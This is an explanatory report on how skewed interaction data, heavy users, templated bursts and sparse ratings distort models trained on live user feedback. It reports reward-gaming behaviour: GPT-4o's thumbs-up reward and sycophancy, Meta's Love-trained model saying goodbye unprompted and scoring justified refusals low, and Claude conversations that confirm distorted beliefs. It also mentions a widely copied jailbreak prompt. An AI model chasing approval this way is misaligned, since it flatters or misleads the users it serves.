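# Data imbalance and outlier dominance in online learning from user interactions

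## How deployed models learn from their users

Online learning from user interactions means updating an AI model with records of how people use it. These records, called interaction data, include what users ask, how the model answers and how the users react. For example, a programmer may accept or delete a suggested line of code, and a reader may mark an answer with a thumbs-down or rephrase the question. The company that runs the model collects this data and trains the next version on it. Strictly, online learning means updating after every example, but here the term covers any repeated updating on data from live use, including updates every night or every few weeks.

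Users give explicit feedback when they leave a rating, such as a thumbs-up. Feedback is implicit when the company has to infer the user's verdict from their behaviour, such as keeping an edit.

People who use a system heavily, such as those who work with a coding assistant all day, leave far more records than people who open it once a week. A single unusual record can also change the model more than many ordinary ones. Because all users share the same model, what it learns from a few of them can change its answers for everyone else.

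### One interaction at Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, took the name Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Its engineers described their update cycle in unusual detail in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026). RL stands for reinforcement learning, or training by reward.

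Suppose a developer asks Composer, Cursor's coding agent, to fix a bug. The request goes to the current checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). Composer reads files, runs commands and edits the code. The developer then keeps the edit, undoes it or writes back to complain, mostly within the hour. Software in the editor turns that reaction into a signal, which Cursor's servers convert into a reward, a number that scores what the model did. Each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from interactions with the current checkpoint. A training step then adjusts all the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Cursor runs evaluations on the new checkpoint and, if nothing has become significantly worse, releases it to users, whose reactions are used in the next cycle. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release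 several checkpoints in a day.

Cursor ran A/B tests, which compare results between users served different versions, to see whether the cycle helped. For Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest. The first two measures also look a lot like the reactions that the training rewards, so they mostly confirm that the training improves what it targets. Jackson and colleagues report only averages over traffic, with no breakdown by user, so the 2.28% rise could come from a small improvement for everybody, or from a large one for the heaviest users and a slight loss for the rest.

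The evaluation before release is also skewed. CursorBench, one of its main parts, consists of tasks from real coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers (Cursor Research Team, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). It can catch a checkpoint that has become worse at the work those engineers do, but one that has become worse for hobbyists or students might well pass.

Cursor does much of its training without live users. For Composer 2, the team ran reinforcement learning in simulated coding environments, chose the mix of tasks itself and never trained on the same prompt twice. But users are harder to simulate than computers, and training on live interactions removes the need to simulate them. The team then no longer controls the mix of tasks, which arrive in whatever proportions users send them, including repeats.

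### Slower and faster schedules

Most other providers update their models less often than Cursor, training on fixed datasets or paid labellers' work and releasing a new model every few months, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in the year after its launch in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, the stage that turns a model with broad knowledge of text into a usable assistant. OpenAI tested many small changes separately, combined them, and put the result through automated evaluations, expert trials, safety tests and a small A/B test. The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

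A single model can be trained on a very large amount of interaction data. Cursor and SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, jointly trained Grok 4.5, released in July 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how developers and agents work with code.

Textbook online learning is the other extreme. The learner sees one example, makes a prediction, receives the right answer and adjusts its weights before seeing the next example. Even Cursor's fast loop uses large batches instead, because its reward signal is too noisy for training to make progress without them. The update schedule changes how skewed data affects the model. If the model updates after every example, one odd example changes the model the next user gets. A large batch dilutes that example, but does not reduce the influence of a group of users who supply much of the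 batch. Retraining every few months leaves time for review, but any skew the review misses enters the model all at once and stays until the next release.

### Companies that train on user interactions

OpenAI and Cursor, for example, both document the practice on their own pages. ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. This training is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and off by default for the business and education products and the API, through which software developers use the models, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in it.

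Cursor may train on prompts, editor actions and code when a user turns off Privacy Mode, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Cursor's *Privacy and data* states that Privacy Mode is on by default for teams and that administrators can prevent members from turning it off.

So the default settings at both companies skew the data towards individuals over organisations before training begins. A bank's developers may use the same model as a student but contribute no data to its next version.

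### Losses, gradients and rewards

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly a model did on one example. For a language model that predicts the next token, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training uses the gradient to move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

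In supervised fine-tuning, people or existing models write good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token. This method needs someone to supply the answers, and users seldom do.

Reinforcement learning needs only a score, called a reward, for each answer the model writes. Training makes highly rewarded answers more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. Since people can't rate every answer, companies often train a second model, called a reward model, on past ratings to predict how people would rate a new answer. Its predictions then serve as the reward.

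Tab, Cursor's feature for suggesting a programmer's next edit, offers a simple case of reward straight from behaviour. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show one only when p exceeds 25%. The training step follows the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model regarded as a rule for choosing actions:

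gradient of the average reward = average of [ R × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the suggestion, R is the reward, π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to that suggestion, and ∇ is the gradient. A Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions at a 28% higher rate.

The formula gives the right answer only if the suggestions come from the same version of the model that the step updates. Such data is called on-policy. After one update the old data is already slightly off-policy, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect data again. This took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, which handled more than 400 million requests a day. Collecting data over only a few hours limits it to the people working in those hours, which the formula does not account for.

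Preference tuning works from comparisons or ratings and can do without a separate reward model. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and reduces the loss

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the model, compared with its starting point, comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻.

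Users rarely see two answers side by side, but their follow-up messages can be used to create pairs of better and worse answers. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.51% of the user messages, people tried again and gave feedback, such as a request for more detail. The researchers had a model rewrite its earlier answer using that feedback and treated the rewrite as preferred to the original. For each request without a follow-up, they generated 64 answers, scored them with a reward model that also received a summary of the user's preferences, and paired the best with the worst.

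Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains a model on single answers labelled good or bad, which is the data a thumbs-up button produces, so it doesn't need pairs of answers. It raises the probability of the good answers relative to the starting model and lowers that of the bad ones.

### An average over examples

All these methods share a form. Write zᵢ for the i-th example, θ for the weights and ℓ for the loss that the method uses. With N examples, training reduces the average

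L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; zᵢ)

Nothing in this expression refers to people. To bring them in, sort the examples by user. If user u supplied nᵤ of them, and Lᵤ(θ) is the average loss on that user's examples alone, the same quantity becomes

L(θ) = Σᵤ (nᵤ/N) Lᵤ(θ)

Because the objective is a plain average over examples, each user counts in proportion to the number of examples they supplied, even if nobody chose that weighting. If 99 users supply ten examples each and one supplies 990, that one user has as much weight as all the others together.

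Examples with larger gradients also have more influence on a training step, because the step uses the average of the examples' gradients. For the next-token loss, the gradient on the correct token's score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The size is 0.01 for a token the model gave 99% probability and 0.99 for one it gave 1%. Rewards scale the gradient as well. Under Tab's simplified reward, accepting a suggestion produces a gradient three times as large as rejecting the same suggestion.

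Training can magnify small differences in reward. One common method scores each of several attempts at the same task by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the last one scores −1.73. It gets the same score if it earns 0.98 instead of 0, although it is then nearly as good as the others. The Composer 2 team left out the division because it would have "massively upweighted" small differences in behaviour when all attempts were equally correct.

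Data imbalance is the gap between the share of the training data that a group of users or requests has and the share it should have under a stated target. If every person should count equally, the heavy user above should have 1% of the weight but has 50%. If every request should count equally, the same data has no imbalance, so the term means little without a stated target. A badly chosen reward is a separate problem. Composer drifted towards asking clarifying questions because of a quirk in its reward function, and a perfectly even spread of users would probably not have prevented that.

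An outlier is an example that differs greatly from the rest in content, reward or effect on the model. It may be an error, an attack, or a rare but valid case, such as a correct answer to a question that hardly anyone asks.

A small share of users or examples dominates a model when it causes most of the change in that model. Dominance depends on both the number of examples and how strongly each one changes the model. It can be established by measuring influence, which is how much the model's weights or outputs would change if one example, or everything from one user, were missing. A user who supplies half the data may have little influence if the model already handles those requests well, because each example then changes the model only slightly. A user with only ten examples can dominate an update if those examples carry extreme rewards.

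## Frequent users and repeated requests

A plain average over examples weights each user by how many messages they send, and a few people send far more than the rest. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in one month, of whom 990 send 2 messages each and 10 send 500 each. The ten heavy users wrote 5,000 of the 6,980 messages, or 71.6%.

The effective number of users puts this concentration into one figure. It is the number of equally active users that would give the same concentration. If user u sends nᵤ messages, it equals

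(Σᵤ nᵤ)² / Σᵤ nᵤ²

The effective number of users is the square of the total message count divided by the sum of the squares of each user's message count. If 1,000 users send 7 messages each, it is 1,000. If 990 users send 2 messages each and the other 10 send 500 each, it is 6,980² / (990 × 2² + 10 × 500²), or about 19. The inverse of this number is the chance that two messages picked at random come from the same user, which is 0.1% in the first case and about 5% in the second.

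Suppose a model learns only how long its answers should be. Light users want 100 words, heavy users want 500, and training minimises the squared distance from what each message's author wants. The learned length is then the average weighted by message count, 0.284 × 100 + 0.716 × 500, or about 387 words. If each user counted equally, it would be 104. So the light users, who make up 99% of all users, get answers almost four times as long as they want.

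A real language model can often avoid this compromise. If heavy users' requests look different from the rest, for example because they contain code, the model can learn to give long answers to those requests and short answers to others. The skew is most harmful when similar requests come from users who want different things.

### How concentrated real traffic is

*ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of the load on AI servers, groups requests to Alibaba's cloud service by client, where a client may be one person or an application with many users. For a small general-purpose model, 29 of 2,412 clients made 90% of the requests over two days. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, 10 of 25,913 clients made half of the requests. If k clients make a share s of all requests, the effective number of clients is at most k/s², however evenly those k clients divide their requests. The effective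 number is therefore at most 36 for the small model and 40 for DeepSeek-R1.

The busiest clients also change from hour to hour. The small model's average input became shorter between midnight and morning, as one large client with short inputs sent more requests. If Cursor's traffic were this concentrated, its five-hour update cycle could train Composer on one customer's habits in the morning and another's in the afternoon.

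*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on another platform, which received 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users over a full year. The mean was more than 19,000 requests per user, although most users sent relatively few. About half of users' repeat requests to the same model came within a tenth of a second of the previous one, which suggests software rather than a person typing. Nixon and colleagues suspect that many of the heaviest users are automated applications or services that pass on other people's requests. They also found groups of accounts that became active together, possibly because one operator was spreading its traffic to stay under the platform's limits. An account can therefore represent thousands of people or only part of one operator's traffic.

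Both studies measured traffic, not training data. Providers may exclude much of this kind of traffic from training, as OpenAI does by default with its API. Consumer chat is also probably less concentrated.

OpenAI (2025) reports that an employee at the 95th percentile of use sends six times as many messages as the median employee. This ratio may understate how concentrated use is, because it doesn't measure use above the 95th percentile. In the 1,000-user example, the user at the 95th percentile sends 2 messages, the same number as the median user.

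### Tokens, messages, conversations and users

The heavy users' share also depends on whether it is measured in messages, tokens or conversations. Suppose their messages average 300 tokens and the light users' messages average 100. Suppose too that each light user has one conversation, while each heavy user has ten conversations of 50 messages.

| Unit that counts equally | Share of the ten heavy users | Effective number of users |
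|---|---|---|
| Token | 88.3% | 13 |
| Message | 71.6% | 19 |
| Conversation | 9.2% | 597 |
| User | 1.0% | 1,000 |

The training code determines which unit counts equally, sometimes without anyone having chosen it. If the code averages the next-token loss over all tokens in a batch, every token counts equally. If it first averages within each answer, every answer counts equally. If it uses one reward per conversation, every conversation counts equally. Users count equally only if someone adds a weight for that purpose.

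Some evidence supports the assumption that heavy users' messages are also bigger. On ChatGPT's Plus plan, OpenAI found that a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. The gap between companies looks similar, and OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* reports that message volume explains only 36% of the difference between firms at the 95th percentile and typical ones. Counting messages would therefore understate how much weight a loss averaged over tokens gives to heavy users. Individual prompts also vary widely in length. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean user prompt of 296 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,609, in the dataset's original release.

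Counting by user instead of by request can change the apparent trend as well as the share. In Nixon and colleagues' data, the median output across all requests fell from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100 over the year. When they took each user's own median instead and grouped users by when they joined, output length changed much less. The comparison isn't exact, because the first measure tracks calendar months and the second tracks joining dates, but a fall in the first need not mean that the typical user now gets shorter answers.

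OpenAI researchers handled the problem by drawing two samples for *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). One had 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users, sampled in proportion to how much each user wrote, and the other had at most six messages per user.

### Averages under a long tail

A long tail also makes averages unreliable. In an early example, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) plots the lengths of 531,044 conversations from 25 October 2022 on Chai, an app where people chat with invented characters. Half had ten messages or fewer, 1.2% had more than 500, and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The longest 0.1%, about 530 conversations, held more than 2.6 million messages in total, while the shorter half, about 265,000 conversations, held at most about 2.7 million.

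To illustrate the tail, the researchers drew a line with a slope of −1.8, which means that the number of conversations of length x falls in proportion to x^(−1.8). Under that law the average length is proportional to

Σ x · x^(−1.8) = Σ x^(−0.8)

and this sum grows without limit as x runs to larger values. The distribution has no finite mean, so the average of a sample never settles down. It tends to rise with the size of the sample, because a larger sample is more likely to catch an enormous conversation. At this slope, collecting sixteen times as many conversations typically doubles the average.

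Irvine and colleagues attributed the problem to the distribution's undefined variance. If the mean is finite, infinite variance only makes the sample average converge slowly. The more serious problem is that a distribution with a slope of −1.8 has no finite mean. That slope was illustrative, not fitted, and the two percentages above suggest a slightly steeper tail, near −2.1, where the mean is finite but the sample average converges to it very slowly. Chai did have a true average because real conversations eventually end, but a few hundred conversations largely determined it.

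In response, the team averaged only over conversations of at most 100 messages. Its reward model data had one row per chatbot turn, so a 5,000-message conversation could supply about 2,500 rows and a ten-message one about five.

### What frequent users ask for

If heavy and light users asked for the same things, the concentration would matter less, since the heavy users' data could stand in for everyone's. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared the two groups on Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They used conversations in its English-language interface from April to September 2024 and left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the remaining people were new. The number of days on which a person was active followed a power law with an exponential cutoff:

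share of users active on k days ∝ k^(−a) · e^(−k/c)

The first factor produces a long tail, and the second makes the tail drop off faster once k is well above c. A simple random sample would have contained mostly occasional users, so Hicke and Tomlinson drew about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and about 250 more with 50 or more active days. Their sample had 11,905 people and 812,650 conversations.

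People active on 26 or more days brought different tasks from those active on ten or fewer. Programming made up 8.9% of the frequent users' conversations and 5.1% of the occasional users', and creative writing made up 6.4% and 3.5%. Frequent users had smaller shares of conversations about travel (1.2% against 3.2%) and about homes and cars (2.6% against 4.9%). They also wrote longer sentences, sent more messages per conversation and had more conversations per day. Differences in activity multiply, so someone who is active on twice as many days as another user, with twice as many conversations a day and twice as many messages in each, sends eight times as many messages.

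Frequent users also completed more of their tasks, but this result is less reliable. A language model judged completion, and two human annotators agreed with each other on only 62% of a test sample. The completion label also mostly reflected whether the user had a concrete task at all.

Hicke and Tomlinson found little sign that occasional Copilot users come to behave like frequent ones. People who went on to use Copilot heavily already differed from other users in their earliest conversations, and the differences between activity levels were about ten times as large as the changes within one person's history. Heavy users' behavior is therefore probably a poor guide to what occasional users will want later, and a model that learns mainly from heavy users will probably keep fitting occasional users less well.

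Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Copilot with WildChat, on which Jin and colleagues trained their models. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and rises as they differ more. The divergence between WildChat's topics and those of Copilot's users was 0.28 for occasional users and 0.19 for the most frequent users. For the purposes of the conversations, such as looking up a fact or generating text, the divergences were 0.34 and 0.26. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat over-represents power users.

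WildChat's skew toward programming comes mostly from who used it, and doesn't necessarily mean that each of them wrote a lot. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT's models through Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and Zhao and colleagues warned that its users probably came largely from the IT community. Even people who visited on only a few days asked about programming in 14.5% of their conversations. Weighting every user equally would therefore not remove the skew.

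WildChat's conversations are also concentrated in a small share of IP addresses. Before their analysis, Hicke and Tomlinson removed addresses that had more than 161 conversations or seemed to belong to shared networks. These 3,099 addresses were less than 0.2% of the total but accounted for about 677,000 conversations, or 21%.

### Bursts of the same request

A frequent request need not come from a frequent user. In WildChat-4.8M, a later and larger release, Hicke and Tomlinson found 774 templates, each defined as the same first 500 characters shared by at least 100 conversations. Conversations that used these templates made up 39% of the dataset, and the ten most common templates accounted for over 15%.

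The most common template appeared 200,698 times, or in 6.27% of the conversations. It told the model to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go, and to add emoji. Another asked for prompts for the image generator Midjourney. *WildVis* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had already shown Midjourney requests as a separate cluster on a map of WildChat conversations. Other templates asked the model to label names in financial text, sort job advertisements or translate recipes. These requests look like software calling a free model, and nine of the top ten templates arrived in intense bursts after September 2024.

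During these bursts, the number of distinct internet addresses also rose sharply, and the share of conversations from returning users fell. A limit on each user's contribution would therefore have excluded little of the burst traffic. Some repetition does come from many separate people. Zhao and colleagues found that 211 users had submitted the same prompt, copied from the web to get around the model's restrictions, 3,903 times in total. The 39% figure is probably an underestimate, because the definition of a template excludes requests reworded in their first few lines.

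### What repetition does to a model

An example that appears k times among N examples has a weight of k/N in the average loss. In next-token training, each copy changes the model less as the model learns the text, because the gradient shrinks. By then, however, training has already changed the model's parameters to store that text, which can leave the model worse at everything else.

Hernandez and colleagues measured the harm from repeated data in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They repeated 0.1% of the training data 100 times, so that it filled 10% of the training run, and kept the other 90% unique. A model with 800 million parameters then performed only as well as a model half its size. They suggest that the damage peaks at an intermediate amount of repetition, where the text is repeated often enough for the model to memorise it and is long enough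 that doing so takes up much of the model's capacity. Induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text and help the model to generalise, were among the most damaged parts of the network.

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) found one 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained with duplicates removed reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy. Memorisation also rises much faster than the number of copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once.

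Repetition does little harm if it is moderate and spread evenly across the data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same dataset were almost as good as fresh text. In the experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, the harm came from repeating a small part of the data many times, and a burst of templated requests would create the same pattern.

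These results come from training on general text and only partly carry over to interaction data. Companies often compute the loss only on the model's answers, so the model doesn't learn to recite the request. The Blockman Go conversations share an opening but not necessarily the messages that follow. Their answers repeat the same style, so a model fine-tuned on the raw data would train on thousands of playful replies with emoji.

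Reinforcement learning differs further because the model writes new attempts each time a request comes up. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a small mathematics model repeatedly on a single problem, and its score on a test of other problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. The training probably drew out ability that the model already had, and the reward came from a known correct answer. A user's approval is a less reliable reward, and training on a repeated request can keep reinforcing whatever one user happens to like.

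### Heavy use as evidence of what matters

A company could argue that heavy users should count for more because they have the most to lose from a bad update and have found work that the model helps with. If the goal is for the average request to go well, a plain average over requests is the right objective. Heavy users also supply many of the difficult professional tasks, which a model can't learn from casual questions about topics like holidays.

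This argument holds as long as each further message reflects further value, but often it doesn't. Chai's conversation lengths spiked at 70 messages because non-paying users could send only 70 a day, so volume partly measured who had a subscription. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that early-career workers and trainees send eight or nine more ChatGPT messages a week than the average active user in the same firm, while managers and executives send fewer. Few employers would conclude that trainees should set the standard for a good report. Poor answers also add to volume, since someone who gets one and tries again sends two messages where a satisfied user sends one. High volume is a fair reason to work on a task, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model should answer everyone else, because that depends on whom the company wants the shared model to serve.

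A heavy user's messages also resemble one another. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that WildChat users settle on a few ways of phrasing requests within a handful of sessions and keep reusing them. By a standard correction from survey statistics, if messages from the same person have a correlation of ρ, n of them provide as much information about users in general as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) messages from separate people. If we assume ρ is 0.1, 500 messages from one person are equivalent to about ten from separate people, and 2 messages are equivalent to 1.8. Each heavy user in the 1,000-user example then has 250 times the weight of a light user but provides only about five times as much information.

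## The few interactions that receive feedback

Even if everyone used a chatbot equally often, its ratings would come from a small, unusual subset of conversations. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 dislike clicks in 40,000 sessions with Tencent's Chinese AI assistant, or about one per 600 sessions.

### Average ratings and average satisfaction

Whether someone rates an answer depends on who they are, what they asked and what they got. Let e(u, t, a) be the probability that user u, asking about topic t, rates answer a. Let s be 1 if the answer satisfied the user and 0 if it didn't. If everyone who rates does so honestly, the expected share of thumbs-up among the ratings is

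average of (e × s) / average of e = average of s + Cov(e, s) / average of e

The covariance, Cov(e, s), is positive if satisfied users are more likely to rate than dissatisfied ones, and negative if they are less likely to. The average rating equals average satisfaction only if the covariance is zero.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 answers satisfy the user, and that 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users leave a rating. The company receives 8 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down, so approval looks like 50% when it is 80%. With ten times the traffic, the company would receive 80 of each, and approval would still look like 50%.

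Differences between topics can cause a similar error. Suppose half the conversations are for companionship and half are about code. Companionship users are satisfied 90% of the time and rate 1% of answers, while coding users are satisfied 60% of the time and rate 0.1%. True satisfaction is 75%, but 87% of the ratings are positive. The company can correct this by weighting each topic's ratings so that the topic counts in proportion to its share of conversations. Correcting the earlier 50% figure is harder, because the company would have to know how satisfied the users who left no rating were.

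The mix of people who rate can also change over time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude from late 2024 to late 2025, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a story of persecution. These became more common in the rated data, but the researchers couldn't tell whether people were using Claude differently or different people were rating it. As models improve, for instance, users may give fewer thumbs-down ratings for simple failures, so other kinds of conversation would make up more of the sample.

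The flagged conversations also had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. Rewarding a model directly for thumbs-up, as OpenAI did in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, could therefore encourage such conversations. An Anthropic preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers did not strongly favour or disfavour them on synthetic prompts.

### Meta's Love reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message to add a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to get more of these reactions. About 0.1% of messages received one. The reactions were concentrated in AI bonding (chats in which people relate to the AI as a companion), recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one to end a conversation warmly.

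The team chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use. New users whose share of loved messages was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. The reactions may not have caused people to stay, since people who already like a product may both love more messages and come back.

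The researchers then trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict whether a message would receive a heart. They used a million examples, of which 100,000 had one, so they raised the share of positives from 0.1% to 10%. This is called upsampling, and it gives the model enough positive examples to learn from. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), the change is from 0.001/0.999 to 0.1/0.9, a factor of 111. If the loved and unloved messages are each random samples of their kind, the odds for every sort of answer rise by that same factor:

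p′/(1 − p′) = 111 × p/(1 − p)

An answer with a true chance of 0.1% now scores 10%, one with 0.2% scores 18%, and one with 1% scores 53%. These scores greatly overstate the probabilities but keep the answers in the same order. Meta mostly needed the order, because its training step sampled four answers to a prompt and moved the model towards the best of them.

The clustering matters because upsampling leaves the mix of loved messages unchanged. Suppose companionship chats are 10% of traffic but receive half the hearts. They then supply 50,000 of the 100,000 positive examples, so the reward model learns what people love largely from those chats. It then applies this to answers to all kinds of requests. Two answers to the same tax question share a topic, so only other differences can affect which scores higher, and the warmer one can gain because it looks more like the messages people loved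 in companionship chats.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in the weight on the Love reward. They randomly assigned users to the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
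| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The moderate version gains about 97 hearts per million, which is only just statistically significant (p = 0.034). This p-value assumes that prompts are independent, but one user can leave many hearts. If such users raised the variance by about 18%, the smaller gain would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

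Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model became more cheerful, and both Love-trained versions ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often. They also said goodbye unprompted. In one case, the model answered a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting, and the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

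Giving every topic equal weight would probably not have prevented the goodbyes, since people can tap a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation on any topic. The main fault was that the reward treated this habit of reacting at the end as a sign of quality. Selective feedback made that possible, though. If satisfied users had reacted to every good answer, farewells would have had no special advantage.

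P[Love] also gave low scores to some justified refusals and poorly distinguished true answers from false ones. The team tried to filter out data that penalised safe behaviour, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward. However, P[Love] predicted Love reactions very well. Across ten other versions of the model, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests.

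### Feedback without a button

Users give far more feedback in their next messages than through the buttons, and most of it is negative. Jin and colleagues classified 26.5% of user messages in WildChat as new attempts with feedback and 1.25% as praise, a ratio of 21 to one. In another 4.77%, users repeated the request without adding anything. After the fifth turn, new attempts with feedback made up 83% of user messages, so people who have long conversations contribute a large share of any dataset of such feedback.

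The Tencent logs show the same imbalance. Hong and colleagues found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, compared with the 65 dislikes. They derived their rules for spotting silent dissatisfaction from the turns around explicit dislikes, so the few people who click dislike helped define what counts as dissatisfaction in everyone else. One rule flags users who reply within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer, which suggests they only skimmed it.

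These signals are also ambiguous. A user may share an answer because it is good or because it is ridiculous. Researchers disagree about how to interpret follow-up questions. *WildReward* (2026), which trained a reward model on about 186,000 reactions from WildChat, counts relevant follow-ups as approval, while *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) counts a request for missing information as a complaint. Politeness doesn't distort actions such as buying a product or returning it, but *Learning through Discernment* (2026) warns that behaviour is a biased signal too.

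Silence is the hardest reaction to interpret. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) leaves out conversations that end in ambiguous silence, and acknowledges that this swaps noisy labels for selection bias. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, keep the silent cases and model them:

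Y = Y* × T

Here Y* is 1 if the user liked the answer, T is 1 if the user is inclined to act on it, and Y is 1 if the company sees an action, such as copying the text. People often copy a good factual answer into a document, but they rarely copy a friendly chat, even when they enjoyed it. If training treats every uncopied answer as bad, the reward model learns to give friendly chat lower scores.

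The researchers tested this on datasets with preference labels from people or other models, and hid some of the positive labels. On one dataset, a reward model that treated silence as dislike explained 15% of the variation in true preferences, and their corrected model explained 52%. They made up the probabilities of reacting, so the experiment shows that the error can be large but not how large it is in practice. The correction also has to separate how many users like an answer from how many of those react to it, when the data contain only the product of the two. A copy rate of 8% could mean that 80% of users like an answer and 10% of those copy it, or that 10% like it and 80% of those copy it. The method's guarantee holds only if its estimates of both proportions are right.

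### Training on dissatisfaction

If complaints are more common than praise, a company could train mainly on complaints. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried this with WildFeedback, a labelled set of 88,920 WildChat conversations. Users expressed dissatisfaction in about 12% of them and satisfaction in 5%. GPT-4 assigned the labels using criteria it had derived from conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, so these labels also depend on the minority of users who give ratings.

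DRIFT uses an answer that a user complained about as the rejected half of a preference pair. The current model then writes a new answer, with the complaint and an instruction to improve in its prompt. This answer becomes the preferred half without any check that it is better. After a round of DPO on these pairs, the updated model writes the new answers for the next round.

SPIN reverses DRIFT's approach by using answers that satisfied users as the preferred ones and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. With about 4,000 examples and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, two rounds of SPIN lowered the score on WildBench, a test built from difficult WildChat requests, from 48.7 to 37.9, while DRIFT raised it to 51.1. Using all of the roughly 11,000 complaints raised DRIFT's score only slightly further, to 51.7, and the extra data made no difference for a 14-billion-parameter model. DRIFT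 did not make the models more toxic or easier to trick into harmful answers.

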